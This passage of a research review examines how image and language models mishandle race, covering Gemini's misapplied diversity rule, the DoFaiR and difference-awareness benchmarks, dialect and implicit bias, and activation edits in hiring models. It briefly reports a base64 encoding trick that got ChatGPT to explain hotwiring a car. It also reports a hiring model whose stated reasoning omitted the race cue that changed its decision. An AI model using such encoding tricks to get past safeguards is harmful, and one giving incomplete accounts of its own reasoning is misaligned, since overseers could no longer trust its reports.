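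For the second, the researchers randomly paired each of 30 white participants with a white or Black partner who was secretly working with the research team. The pairs played what the researchers called the Political Correctness Game, in which one player asked questions to work out which face in a set of photos was the target. White participants were less likely to use race as a descriptor when their partner was Black, and avoiding it made them communicate less well and do worse at the game.

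In an invented set of 40 photos, 20 of the people are Black, 20 are white, and 10 wear glasses. Asking about race always leaves 20 photos, while asking about glasses leaves 25 on average (10 a quarter of the time and 30 the rest of the time). A player who never asks about race therefore usually needs more questions.

There is no obvious reason for a norm against judging people by race to forbid this question, since a correct answer identifies a photo and harms nobody. The participants had extended the norm to a case where it served little purpose and hurt their performance, though they may have understood this. *Seeing Race and Seeming Racist?* (Apfelbaum, Sommers and Norton, 2008) found that white participants' willingness to acknowledge race depended heavily on social pressure, most clearly among those concerned about appearing biased.

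This makes the participants more like Google than like Gemini. If mathbabe is right about Google's motive, the company also took a rule too far because it worried about how it would look. The participants' behaviour is weaker evidence that people misunderstand a rule's purpose, which is the mistake critics attribute to Gemini.

The result may not apply to everyone, either. The second experiment was small and included only white participants. *The impact of social norms on navigating race* (Meyers, 2021) points out that both this research and the 2008 experiments took place in Massachusetts, where most people are white. In more racially diverse places, people may not connect talking about race with prejudice, so they may have less reason to avoid it.

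### Wider, more uniform and easier to see

People can also apply a rule about race too broadly, but Gemini did so much more widely. Someone who avoids mentioning race in a guessing game would be very unlikely to draw a Black Nazi when asked for a German soldier. Gemini applied its variety rule to popes, Vikings and medieval kings as well as soldiers, and an illustrator would not normally think the race of any of these figures was left open. Astral Codex Ten had noted that some of ChatGPT's failures were similarly strange, ones that "no human would ever replicate". For example, ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the request was in base 64, a way of encoding text.

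Human mistakes are also less uniform. The white participants behaved differently depending on who sat opposite them, and the norm may vary from place to place. If 1,000 illustrators each drew one German soldier and 2% of them applied the variety rule by mistake, 20 pictures would be wrong, and colleagues could correct the 20 people who drew them. If a single image generator misapplied the rule every time, all 1,000 pictures would be wrong. Gemini's results varied between attempts, but within days users in many places were getting the same kind of error.

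Finally, Gemini's errors were far easier to see, because anyone could repeat a request and post the picture. A player who decides not to ask a question leaves no such record, so Norton and colleagues needed a controlled experiment to detect the pattern.

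## 2024 to 2026: testing whether image and language models know when race matters

Nobody outside Google could find out whether Gemini had lacked an exception for history or had failed to apply one, but researchers could add diversity instructions to other image generators and count the historical errors that followed. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an open model, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They could not test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating images of people after it depicted Nazis as racially diverse in February 2024.

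### What a diversity instruction costs in accuracy

The team's test, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. The language model GPT-4o generated the events and groups. Software then searched Wikipedia for passages about the participants, and GPT-4o used those passages to record which races or genders were present and which was most common.

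The researchers asked each generator to show the faces of representative members of the group. They tried every request on its own and with each of two diversity instructions from earlier studies. One asked for people from diverse racial or gender groups, and the other added the condition that anyone could have the role, whatever their race or gender. A classifier called FairFace then sorted the faces into seven racial groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

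The main score is the percentage of the seven groups for which the picture matches the historical record on whether the group was present. The table applies this score to an invented event in which everyone was white.

| Picture | Errors | Score for groups present | Score for most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six white people | None | 7 of 7, or 100% | 100% |
| Four white people, one Black and one East Asian | Two groups wrongly present | 5 of 7, or 71% | 100% |
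| Six Black people | One group wrongly present, one missing | 5 of 7, or 71% | 71% |

The last two pictures get the same main score, even though the third is clearly further from the record. The researchers therefore scored the most common group separately.

Without a diversity instruction, DALL-E 3 scored 64.90% on which racial groups were present. It scored 56.63% with one instruction and 56.39% with the other, so the average picture went from about 2.5 errors on the seven groups to about 3. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.70% to 58.56% with one instruction and 60.79% with the other.

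The instructions made DALL-E 3's pictures more racially varied in 54.7% of the race cases. In 63.8% of those cases, or about a third of all the race cases, the pictures also became less accurate. Some of the others may have become more varied without losing accuracy because the real group included people of several races.

### Looking up the history first

Wan and colleagues then had GPT-4o provide historical information before DALL-E 3 drew anything. In one version, GPT-4o wrote down what it could recall about the participants' race and gender. In another, it summarised passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Either way, the facts went into the image request along with the diversity instruction. For comparison, the team also tried only telling a language model to think step by step.

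| What DALL-E 3 received | Groups present, first instruction | Groups present, second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction only | 56.63% | 56.39% |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 64.81% | 62.92% |
| Instruction and recalled facts | 66.09% | 60.89% |
| Instruction and retrieved facts | 68.55% | 69.46% |

Only retrieved facts beat the 64.90% baseline under both instructions. Recalled facts beat it under one instruction but did worse than plain reasoning under the other. Reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy on race, but after correctly working out that only men had taken part in an event, the language model could still plan to change this to satisfy the diversity instruction. A remedy therefore has to find the relevant fact and give it priority over the instruction.

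The lookup supplies the exceptions that a plain diversity instruction lacks, without anyone having to list cases such as soldiers, popes and Vikings in advance. If a user asks for a German soldier in 1943, the lookup finds that nearly all of these soldiers were white men, and the software adds this to the request. The request now states race and gender, so the diversity instruction has almost nothing left to vary. If a user asks for a person walking a dog, the lookup finds no such limit and the instruction applies as before.

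This is not a representational fix, because the image model's weights stay the same. But unlike blocking a word or a topic, it can separate requests that should produce varied images from those that shouldn't. It requires an image model that can follow a long request. The team could not try it on Stable Diffusion, which failed to produce meaningful pictures from the longer text.

### Weaknesses in the test

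Two volunteers checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct. FairFace probably introduced more errors. If it classifies each face correctly 95% of the time, it will misclassify at least one face in 40% of pictures of ten people, and a single mistake can add a race that isn't in the picture. FairFace also has no category for Native Americans, so it cannot classify them correctly even when the picture is accurate.

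These faults affect pictures made with and without the instructions, so they cast more doubt on the scores than on the differences between them. They may help explain why DALL-E 3 appeared to draw about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture even without an instruction. Another possible cause is OpenAI's prompt rewriting, which users had complained added ethnicities to their requests, because the team used the default settings of OpenAI's API. But Stable Diffusion scored about as low without any rewriting, so rewriting is unlikely to be the main cause.

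The remedy has a more serious problem: the software searched Wikipedia with the same kinds of queries that had produced the answer key, and GPT-4o interpreted the passages both times. If an article led GPT-4o to a wrong answer, the picture and the key could contain the same error, and the test would count the picture as a success. Part of the rise to 69% may therefore come from pictures that repeat the key's errors.

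The gender results seem to contain a copying error, because DALL-E 3's four scores under one instruction are identical to Stable Diffusion's. The paper's headline figure, that diversity instructions increased the divergence from the real level of diversity by 182%, includes these scores. For race alone, the increase was about 57%.

### Difference awareness in language models

Looking up facts helps only if the language model can determine whether they should affect the answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models for this ability. It defines "difference awareness" as the ability to distinguish between groups when the facts or the context call for it, for example by recognizing that the US military draft applies to men and not to women.

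The test contains 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets of 2,000. In each set, half the questions call for a distinction between groups and half call for equal treatment. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts, such as which racial group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One normative question is whether a Lakota or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

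The researchers used two scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. If a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, its difference awareness is 60%. If it also needlessly singles out a group in 200 of the other 1,000, its contextual awareness is 75%, because 600 of its 800 correct or needless distinctions are correct. A model that always treats groups the same has a difference awareness of zero, although it answers every equal-treatment question correctly.

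Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups the same. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95% on two popular tests of this kind but rarely exceeded 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, which suggests that making models more capable may not be enough to fix the problem.

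The team also added common debiasing prompts, such as a request for an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes. These prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, most sharply on the normative questions. They also made some factual answers worse. After a request to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither men nor women were. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised difference awareness but also led the models to make more needless distinctions.

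Gemini's diversity instruction added variety to images where it was historically inaccurate, while these debiasing prompts removed real differences from answers. Each applies its correction to every case, without specifying exceptions.

Most of the questions reflect American or Western circumstances, and the normative answers are disputable. Someone who opposes affirmative action, for example, would mark one whole set differently. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets that match their purpose and values instead of averaging all eight. The scores also combine race with gender, religion and other traits, so they don't show how well a model handles race alone.

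### Asking first whether the group matters

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on the normative questions by having ten models first decide whether group membership was relevant and then answer. Of the five methods compared, this one produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The researchers conclude that models are often capable of difference awareness but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule.

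The first step can go wrong too. One set of questions asks whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black or white Americans into a given job. In the answer key, yes is correct only where one group is underrepresented. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column is calculated from the model's overall accuracy.

| How the model answered | Correct when a distinction was needed | Correct when equal treatment was needed |
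|---|---|---|
| Directly | 77% | 44% |
| After deciding whether the group mattered | 90% | 14% |
| After the researchers supplied the right decision | 92% | 80% |

Luna decided that the group mattered in 96.7% of the questions, when it actually mattered in half. It had learned little about when the exception didn't apply, so the extra step mostly made it apply the exception everywhere. When the researchers supplied the right decision, Luna could use it well. The extra step helped another model, GLM-5.1, much more, raising its overall accuracy on this set from 55% to 71%.

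Zhang and colleagues also found that follow-up prompts reduced Luna's difference awareness on these questions from 77% to an average of 25%. One of the three prompts only repeated the question, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing language. But two of the three cut the score below 7%, and at least one of those two contained debiasing language.

Training can teach the distinction more directly. In *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), models only had to classify whether a question called for a distinction. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, initially answered yes to 88.6% of the questions and was right on 39.0%. Training on explanations written by another model, followed by a repair stage, raised its accuracy to 68.8%. Its accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment rose from 11.3% to 72.6%, while its accuracy on the others hardly changed. Some of the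 overall gain came from giving usable answers, since more than a quarter of the original responses were refusals or too vague to score.

This is a representational fix, and its first version had a side effect. Asked whether a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, the original model gave a wrong but harmless answer. The trained model correctly answered yes, but its explanation was that Catholics had a superior understanding of morality. Checking only the yes-or-no answers would have missed this. The team found such explanations by comparing the two models' outputs, then retrained the model on safer explanations, which reduced the number of harmful ones by 72.6%.

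The final model answered 97% of the normative questions correctly but only 65% of the descriptive ones. It may have learned the style of the test as well as the principle, because Wang's team had intended the questions for evaluation, not training, and had made some sets by rewording a few dozen scenarios. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of responses that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, which is better evidence that what the model learned generalised.

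### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT wrote a description and a separate model drew the picture. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o, and said it could use all of the model's knowledge. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two systems.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that matched the expected people when history or the request determined them | 92% | 97% |
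| White people in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Black people in pictures of individuals | 0% | 19% |
| Men in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Requests for individuals that produced more than one race in 20 attempts | 52% | 85% |

Variety and historical accuracy improved together, so a generator doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the new design from the effect of new training or instructions. It planned to add more diverse examples to post-training, which would be a representational fix.

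The 97% comes from an easy test, because OpenAI used only requests with a single right answer, such as "The founding fathers". It did not publish how many requests it used. A generator could pass by drawing white men whenever a request mentioned early American history, even though it would then never draw the two Black senators of the 1870s. DoFaiR includes mixed groups, which is one reason DALL-E 3's 65% on DoFaiR is not comparable to its 92% on OpenAI's test.

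In April 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web before drawing. This resembles the DoFaiR remedy, although OpenAI does not present it as a way to prevent racial errors. Neither this document nor the later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives results for demographic defaults or historical accuracy, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the 2025 figures have improved.

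Independent audits in 2026 found that many image generators still draw too many white people. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found this in most of the models it tested when the prompt didn't specify race. Chinese models had similar defaults, and some of them produced faces that did not match China's population even when prompted in Chinese. All the models drew too many people under 40.

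*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used requests that hint at race through a surname, job or place, and compared the pictures with US census data. Google's Imagen-4 Fast over-represented white people by 20% for requests about jobs. It drew too few Black people for every request where their real share was above 5%. The results are limited evidence about the Gemini app, which may add its own instructions, but they suggest that Google's image models had not acquired a lasting tendency to avoid depicting white people.

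The 2026 survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* criticises audits that define fairness as equal representation without justifying that target. A generator that draws equal numbers of every group will pass such an audit but fail one that requires its images to match the census.

### Where looking up the facts fails

A lookup works best when the request names a well-documented event. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) tested vaguer requests, such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". It used three open models to generate 30,000 images covering 100 activities and ten periods. This example doesn't name a country, so software that checked an encyclopedia before drawing couldn't find the listener's race there. The researchers had the same problem and had to compare the images with a language model's estimates of who would have been plausible.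 The image models also made historical errors unrelated to race, such as adding headphones to an 18th-century scene.

Even when records exist, they can mislead. For example, a hypothetical article about a miners' strike might name five union leaders, all white, without mentioning that a third of the miners were Black. A language model that relied on the article would prompt the image generator to draw only white miners. The diversity instruction alone might have produced a more accurate picture.

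Fiction raises a different problem, because the user may not want historical accuracy. A theatre might need a poster of a Black actor as George Washington, and a novelist might imagine a Roman Empire that conquered China. OpenAI expects its model to follow any traits the user specifies, even if the result is historically inaccurate. That rule covers the poster if the user mentions the actor's race. But the novelist may not specify anyone's race, and a lookup would return facts about the real empire rather than the fictional one.

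People dispute what certain ancient rulers and religious figures looked like, and modern racial categories may not fit them. If a lookup presents one answer as settled, the image generator repeats that answer for every user.

Facts also cannot settle what a picture of the present should show. If the software looks up chief executives, it will find that most are men, and drawing only men would bring back the bias that diversity instructions were meant to correct. Wang and colleagues suggest retrieving facts for descriptive questions but seeking more human guidance on normative ones. When a request is unclear about which kind of answer the user wants, they favour offering a choice. Their example is the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender, translated as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". An image generator could similarly ask a user who wants a Viking crew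 whether the picture is for a history lesson or a fantasy novel.

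## 2024 to 2026: language models that pass direct tests for racism and fail indirect ones

The tests of difference awareness named groups explicitly, but other researchers have had language models judge people whose race is only implied. Many models show little explicit bias, meaning they describe Black people favourably when asked about them directly. The same models can still show implicit bias, which appears only in indirect tasks, such as guessing what a stranger is like from a tweet.

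### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. To test language models, they replaced the recordings with tweets in Standard American English and African American English (AAE), which hate-speech filters had often mistaken for abuse, and never mentioned race in the prompts. One part of the study used 2,019 AAE tweets, each with a standard translation. For example, the translation of "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" began "I am so happy".

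The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave various adjectives as the next word. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the AAE version of a tweet and 0.2% after the standard one. Both versions mean the same thing, so the dialect must account for the difference. The team repeated this with several wordings of the sentence on 12 models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4.

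The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. To measure explicit bias, the team also used prompts that named African Americans. For three of the models, the table shows the five adjectives most strongly associated with each kind of prompt.

| Model | African Americans, when named | Speakers of AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
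| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The adjectives the models chose for speakers of African American English were more negative on average than those Americans had chosen for African Americans in any of the earlier studies, including the one from 1933.

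Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The jobs they associated most with AAE included cook, soldier and guard, and those they associated least included psychologist, professor and economist. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used Standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of Standard English speakers. No court decides cases this way, so the gaps are better evidence of what the models associate with the dialect than of how much harm those associations cause. But companies already use AI to screen job applicants' social media posts, where dialect would show.

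Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on Appalachian English and on text with random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain the results. Single features of AAE, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

### What human feedback changed

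The team compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see how that training affects these associations. The table shows how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Prompt | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
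| Quotes a text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row shows a large improvement, while the change in the second is not statistically significant. (The journal article prints the first figure as +0.221, but the test result beside it fits only the −0.221 in the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).)

The gap between explicit and implicit bias widened only because the explicit answers improved. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap, but the figures don't show that feedback made implicit bias worse. With nine prompts per condition, the test could easily have missed a small change in either direction. GPT-3.5 may also differ from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback.

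The team's explanation is that the web is full of both kinds of prejudice, but developers recognise and remove mainly the open kind. Common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Without such examples, "do not insult Black people" and "do not judge people by their race" would fit the ratings equally well, and training seems to have produced the narrower rule. Gemini, by contrast, applied its diversity rule to too many cases.

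Larger models processed AAE better than smaller ones and showed less explicit bias, but their implicit bias was stronger.

### Sorting words into "black" and "white"

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap using a simpler test on eight models trained with human feedback. When questions on a standard bias test gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. But when the researchers asked it to write "black" or "white" beside each of 16 words, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous", and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, such as "awful". The study, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025, found this kind of bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

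Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared the base version of Meta's open model Llama 3, which had learned only from a large body of text, with the aligned version, which Meta had also post-trained. Both had learned from the same text, so this comparison isolates the effect of post-training better than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The 9,232 prompts came in pairs matched for length and wording. In an implicit prompt, the model had to write "black" or "white" after each of two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", using each colour word once. In the matching explicit prompt, it had to rate how far it agreed that one colour word was more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". Other pairs contrasted unpleasant adjectives with pleasant ones, or "guilty" and similar words with "innocent". The table gives the share of responses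 from the largest version tested, with 70 billion weights, that linked "black" to the weapon, the unpleasant adjective or guilt.

| Type of prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Result without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

An unbiased model would score 50% on the implicit prompts, because it has to give one of the words to "black" and a random choice would be the stereotyped one half the time. Post-training removed most of the explicit bias but raised the implicit score from 14 to 41 points above chance.

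### Testing whether the model reads "black" as a colour

Sun and colleagues suspected that post-training had taught the model to be careful when race comes up, but that in a list of words it no longer recognised "black" as possibly referring to race. They tested this with activation patching. As a language model reads a word, each of its layers represents the word as a list of numbers, called activations. Copying these numbers from one prompt into another can help show what they represent. The team did this with a smaller version of Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, in four steps:

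1. Ask the model whether the placeholder "something" refers to race or colour, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Give the model a word-sorting prompt and save its activations for "black" and "white" at one layer.
3. Ask the question from step 1 again, but replace the activations for "something" with the saved ones.
4. Record how much the probability of each answer changed, then repeat this for every layer and average the changes.

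The "race blind score" is the average change for "color" minus the average change for "race". For example, if the probability of "color" rises from 40% to 55% and that of "race" falls from 40% to 36%, the score is 0.15 − (−0.04) = 0.19. A positive score means the activations suggest colour more than race.

| Words in the sorting prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
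| "black" and "white", with an instruction to treat them purely as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The aligned model represented the plain words almost exactly as it did when the prompt identified them as colours. Its score for the names shows that it could still represent race. The base model scored close to zero in all three cases, so its representations remained ambiguous between the two meanings.

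This test allows only two answers, so the team also had the models describe their own activations in words. On the sorting prompts, the aligned model gave about 74% fewer race-related descriptions than the base model.

### Making the model notice race

If the model gave stereotyped answers because it failed to represent race, strengthening that representation should reduce them. To test this, Sun and colleagues saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the model as it processed the sorting prompts. The smaller aligned model's share of stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The effect was largest for weapons, where the share fell from 90% to 57.5%. Inserting the activations in early layers worked best, and inserting them after layer 18 of the model's 32 had little or no effect.

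Fine-tuning the model worked better, reducing stereotyped answers to 42.4%. The team used 431 examples written by GPT-4o, each pairing an ambiguous sentence about black and white with a response that treated the words as racial terms. Training only the early layers worked equally well, while training only the later layers reduced stereotyped answers to 58.7%.

Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% when the team trained only the early layers. However, the model more often made a positive remark about the subject without answering the question. This happened in 0.7% of responses before training, 3.7% after early-layer training, and about 17% after training the later layers or all layers.

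The starting figure of 61.1% complicates the explanation, because the smaller model had been through post-training and still failed the direct test badly, whereas the larger one agreed with only 8.13% of the explicit statements. The researchers did the activation patching and both interventions on the smaller model. The larger model, which does show the contrast between explicit and implicit bias, may work the same way, but these experiments don't establish that. The researchers also inferred from the change in the answers that a safety mechanism switches on when the model detects race, but they never observed this happening.

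### Prejudice or colour symbolism?

The score of 91.4% may have a less alarming explanation. English speakers associate black with mourning and villains, and many guns are black. A model that treats "black" as a colour and matches it with "tragic" or "revolver" could be repeating these associations without connecting them to Black people.

Two of the team's control tests support this. When instructed to consider the words purely as colours, the larger aligned model gave the stereotyped answer 93.6% of the time, slightly more than without the instruction. When given typically Black and white first names instead, it did so 38.5% of the time, which is below chance. If the model strongly associated Black people with weapons and guilt, one might expect the names to produce stereotyped answers too.

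The results with names do not rule out hidden prejudice. Sun and colleagues argue that a recognisably Black name may itself make an aligned model careful. Their score also counts every response except a stereotyped pairing as unbiased, so any refusals would have pushed it below 50%.

Under both explanations, the aligned model reads "black" as a colour, but they differ on whether the resulting answer is racially biased. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the intention. This standard is reasonable for a public chatbot, since a user who sees "guilty – black" on the screen has good reason to object. But by this standard the 91.4% measures how often the output could offend, and is much weaker evidence of how the model would treat a Black person. The rise from 64.1% may mean only that post-training made the model read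 the words as colours more consistently. Using "Black person" and "white person" in the sorting prompts would remove most of the ambiguity without introducing names.

Colour symbolism can't explain the results of Hofmann and colleagues, because the matched tweets differed only in dialect. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the bias was strongest with the words "black" and "dark", weaker with African and Arab names, and absent with Asian and Hispanic names. So some of the implicit bias in these models is about people rather than colours, but tests that use colour words probably exaggerate it.

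### Hiring with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found gaps in the opposite direction in hiring. Earlier researchers had given language models job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and had found that a simple instruction not to consider race or gender eliminated any bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with four different anti-bias instructions, then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

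The gaps came back even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. When details about Meta were included, the gap between Black and white applicants' interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, an open model. The gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap in the study's main results was 12 points.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language on Meta's careers page about welcoming "people from all backgrounds" caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed all such phrases. Post-training that rewards favourable statements about Black people and women could have caused the gaps, though the study did not test that.

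Bai and colleagues had found the reverse. When GPT-4 had to match a Black and a white candidate with two jobs, it tended to recommend the Black candidate as a secretary and the white one as an executive. GPT-4 compared the candidates directly, while Karvonen and Marks had each application judged separately. This difference may have affected the results, because *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models show more bias against AAE when they compare two tweets than when they rate each one separately. The two hiring tests also used different models, and only Karvonen and Marks included anti-bias instructions, so there are several possible reasons for the opposite results.

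When the models were told to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared in the test with Meta's details, but it returned when they could accept only the top 10% of applicants. An employer could not have detected the bias from the explanations alone. For 63 applications, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

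### Removing race from the calculation

Karvonen and Marks then changed how four open models processed the applications. Their method resembles the subtraction of gender from word embeddings, but it acts on the activations while the model is reading:

1. Give the model many short texts about people of two races, and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction along which the activations vary with race.
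3. Find the point on this direction halfway between the two groups.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activations to this midpoint along the race direction and leave the rest of them unchanged.

The edit changes the activations from v, the original list of numbers, to v − (v·u − b)u, where u is the direction and b is the midpoint. If activations average 3 along this direction for Black people and 1 for white people, the midpoint is 2. An application from DeShawn might score 2.9 and the same application from Jake might score 1.2. After the edit, both score 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to treat them differently. The researchers made the same edit for gender and applied both edits at every layer.

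The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The directions came from simple artificial texts, but they also worked on real applications. They worked, too, when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership in an alumni group for a historically Black college, such as Howard University. This suggests that the models represent race similarly whether they infer it from a name or from a college.

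After the edit, two of the models scored less than half a percentage point lower on a general knowledge test, and the smallest, Gemma-3 12B, scored 3.7 points lower. In preliminary tests, setting the race direction to zero instead of the midpoint had left some models unable to give valid answers.

This edit is closer to a suppression fix than a representational one, because the model's weights stay the same and the race information comes back when the operator switches the edit off. Most suppression fixes block an output, but this one suppresses a concept inside the model. Karvonen and Marks don't claim to have erased race from the models, and the studies of word embeddings suggest that traces of it could remain in other directions. An employer needs access to a model's activations to make the edit, so it can't use this method on a product such as GPT-4o.

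### Why removing race helped in one study and adding it helped in the other

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by strengthening that information. Differences between the tasks they studied could explain why opposite methods both worked.

| | Karvonen and Marks | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to interview an applicant | Match "black" and "white" with two other words |
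| Relevance of race | Should not affect the decision | One possible meaning of the words |
| Likely fault | The model inferred race and used it | The model overlooked race and relied on associations with colour |
| Measure of bias | Difference in interview rates between groups | Share of stereotyped pairings |
| Change that helped | Removing race and gender | Strengthening race |

The hiring test compares two versions of the same application. Removing race makes them look more alike to the model, so the gap should shrink whichever group the model favoured, even if the model doesn't recognise that discrimination is wrong.

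In the sorting test, a model with no concept of race could still match "black" with "revolver" because it associates the colour with guns. To avoid the stereotyped answer, the model first has to interpret "black" as a word that might refer to people. The added activations made that interpretation more likely.

If this explanation is right, swapping the methods should fail. Removing race from Llama 3 should leave its sorting score near 97%, and making a hiring model more aware of race could widen the gap in interview rates. Neither team tried the swap, and they used different models, which could explain part of the contrast.

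A program that only screens job applications does not need information about race, although the employer still needs it to check the results for discrimination. Removing this information from a general chatbot would do more damage, because the chatbot has to recognise racist insults and answer questions like those of Wang and colleagues, where the right answer depends on a real difference between groups.

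Dialect is a harder case. Removing race might help, since it worked when a college was the only clue to race. Making race more prominent might also help, since GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when a prompt named them. But a model that recognised AAE speakers as Black could favour them, as the hiring models favoured applicants with Black names, which would also be unequal treatment.

### Tests on newer models

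The commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) presents it as a general finding that alignment training reduces explicit bias but does not stop implicit bias from growing as models get larger. Results from other 2026 work are more mixed.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) supports part of the claim. The 11 models it tested showed little bias when a question named a group and more when the question only hinted at the group through typical characteristics. But simply adding a safety instruction to the prompt reduced the implicit bias by 59% on average, though the effect varied widely between models. Step-by-step reasoning cut the bias by 92% in Qwen3-32B but slightly increased it in Phi-4-mini. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that reasoning helps only in some cases. The hiring results are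 a reason to repeat such tests with realistic details before relying on a safety instruction.

In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, an AI safety vendor, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1, for nine kinds of bias. They conclude that alignment suppresses stereotypes on direct tests and leaves them intact on indirect ones, but several of their figures don't fit this.

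In the most direct task, the models had to choose which of two groups should receive authority or resources. They refused 16.1% of these prompts on average, and when they did answer, they chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time. In an indirect task, completing sentences, they refused less often (9.7%) but gave fewer stereotyped answers (81.5%). GPT-5.4-mini gave the stereotyped answer every time it answered the direct task, but only 57.4% of the time in the indirect one. Apart from their refusals, these models failed the direct test. How the team wrote or scored the questions may partly explain results so close to 100%. On another direct task, choosing the more plausible of two scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotyped option only 15.6% of the time.

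The refusal rates are easier to reconcile with the earlier research. In a fill-in-the-blank task about race, the models refused 13.6% of prompts with a negative description, such as "criminal", and 3.4% of those with a positive one, such as "respected". When they answered, they nearly always chose the group that fit the stereotype. The difference in refusal rates would be expected if the models had mainly learned to avoid insults, but not if they had learned to treat races equally.

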